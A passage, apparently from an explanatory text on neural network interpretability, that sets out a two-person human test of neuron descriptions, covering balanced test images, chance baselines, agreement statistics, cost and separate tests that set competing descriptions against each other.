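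4. Give a second person the descriptions and the 40 test images in random order, without heatmaps or activations. This person assigns each image to an interval.
5. Repeat the test with new pairs of people, using naming images without heatmaps for some pairs and heatmaps of a different neuron for others.

The comparison in the last step shows whether the heatmaps add anything to the images, and whether it matters that they belong to the right neuron. The test images have no heatmaps because a heatmap's brightness could reveal the interval.

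Using two people prevents the namer's unstated knowledge from improving the predictions. Oikarinen and Weng similarly say that in automatic tests, one model should write the description and another should use it, because if the same model did both, a misunderstood concept could still get a high score.

The test needs an equal number of images from each interval. If the images followed the dataset's natural frequencies, a person who always answered "lowest interval" would be right about 86 percent of the time. With ten images per interval, a person who guesses at random gets ten right on average and has about a 3 percent chance of getting 16 or more.

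A person can get a high score by reliably recognising only one interval. Someone who recognises every image from the lowest interval but guesses among the other three gets 20 out of 40 right on average. In that case, the description helps them distinguish weak activations from stronger ones, but not rank the stronger ones. A table of predicted against actual intervals would show this.

One pair of people and one neuron aren't enough for a general conclusion. In the covering experiment, agreement between participants was modest, at most 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Accuracy also varied widely between neurons. Testing every neuron is expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that it would cost about 25,000 dollars to test the roughly 7,000 channels of InceptionV1 in their simpler task. Testing a random selection of neurons is more realistic and avoids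 including only those with attractive heatmaps.

A description can correctly predict the activation intervals of test images and still be wrong about what activates the neuron. If "wasp" and "yellow and black stripes" predict different intervals for only 5 percent of the images, a test with 40 images contains about two that could show which description is right. Images on which the descriptions disagree, such as the greyscale wasp and the warning tape, therefore belong in a separate test, with the predictions written down before anyone runs the network on them.
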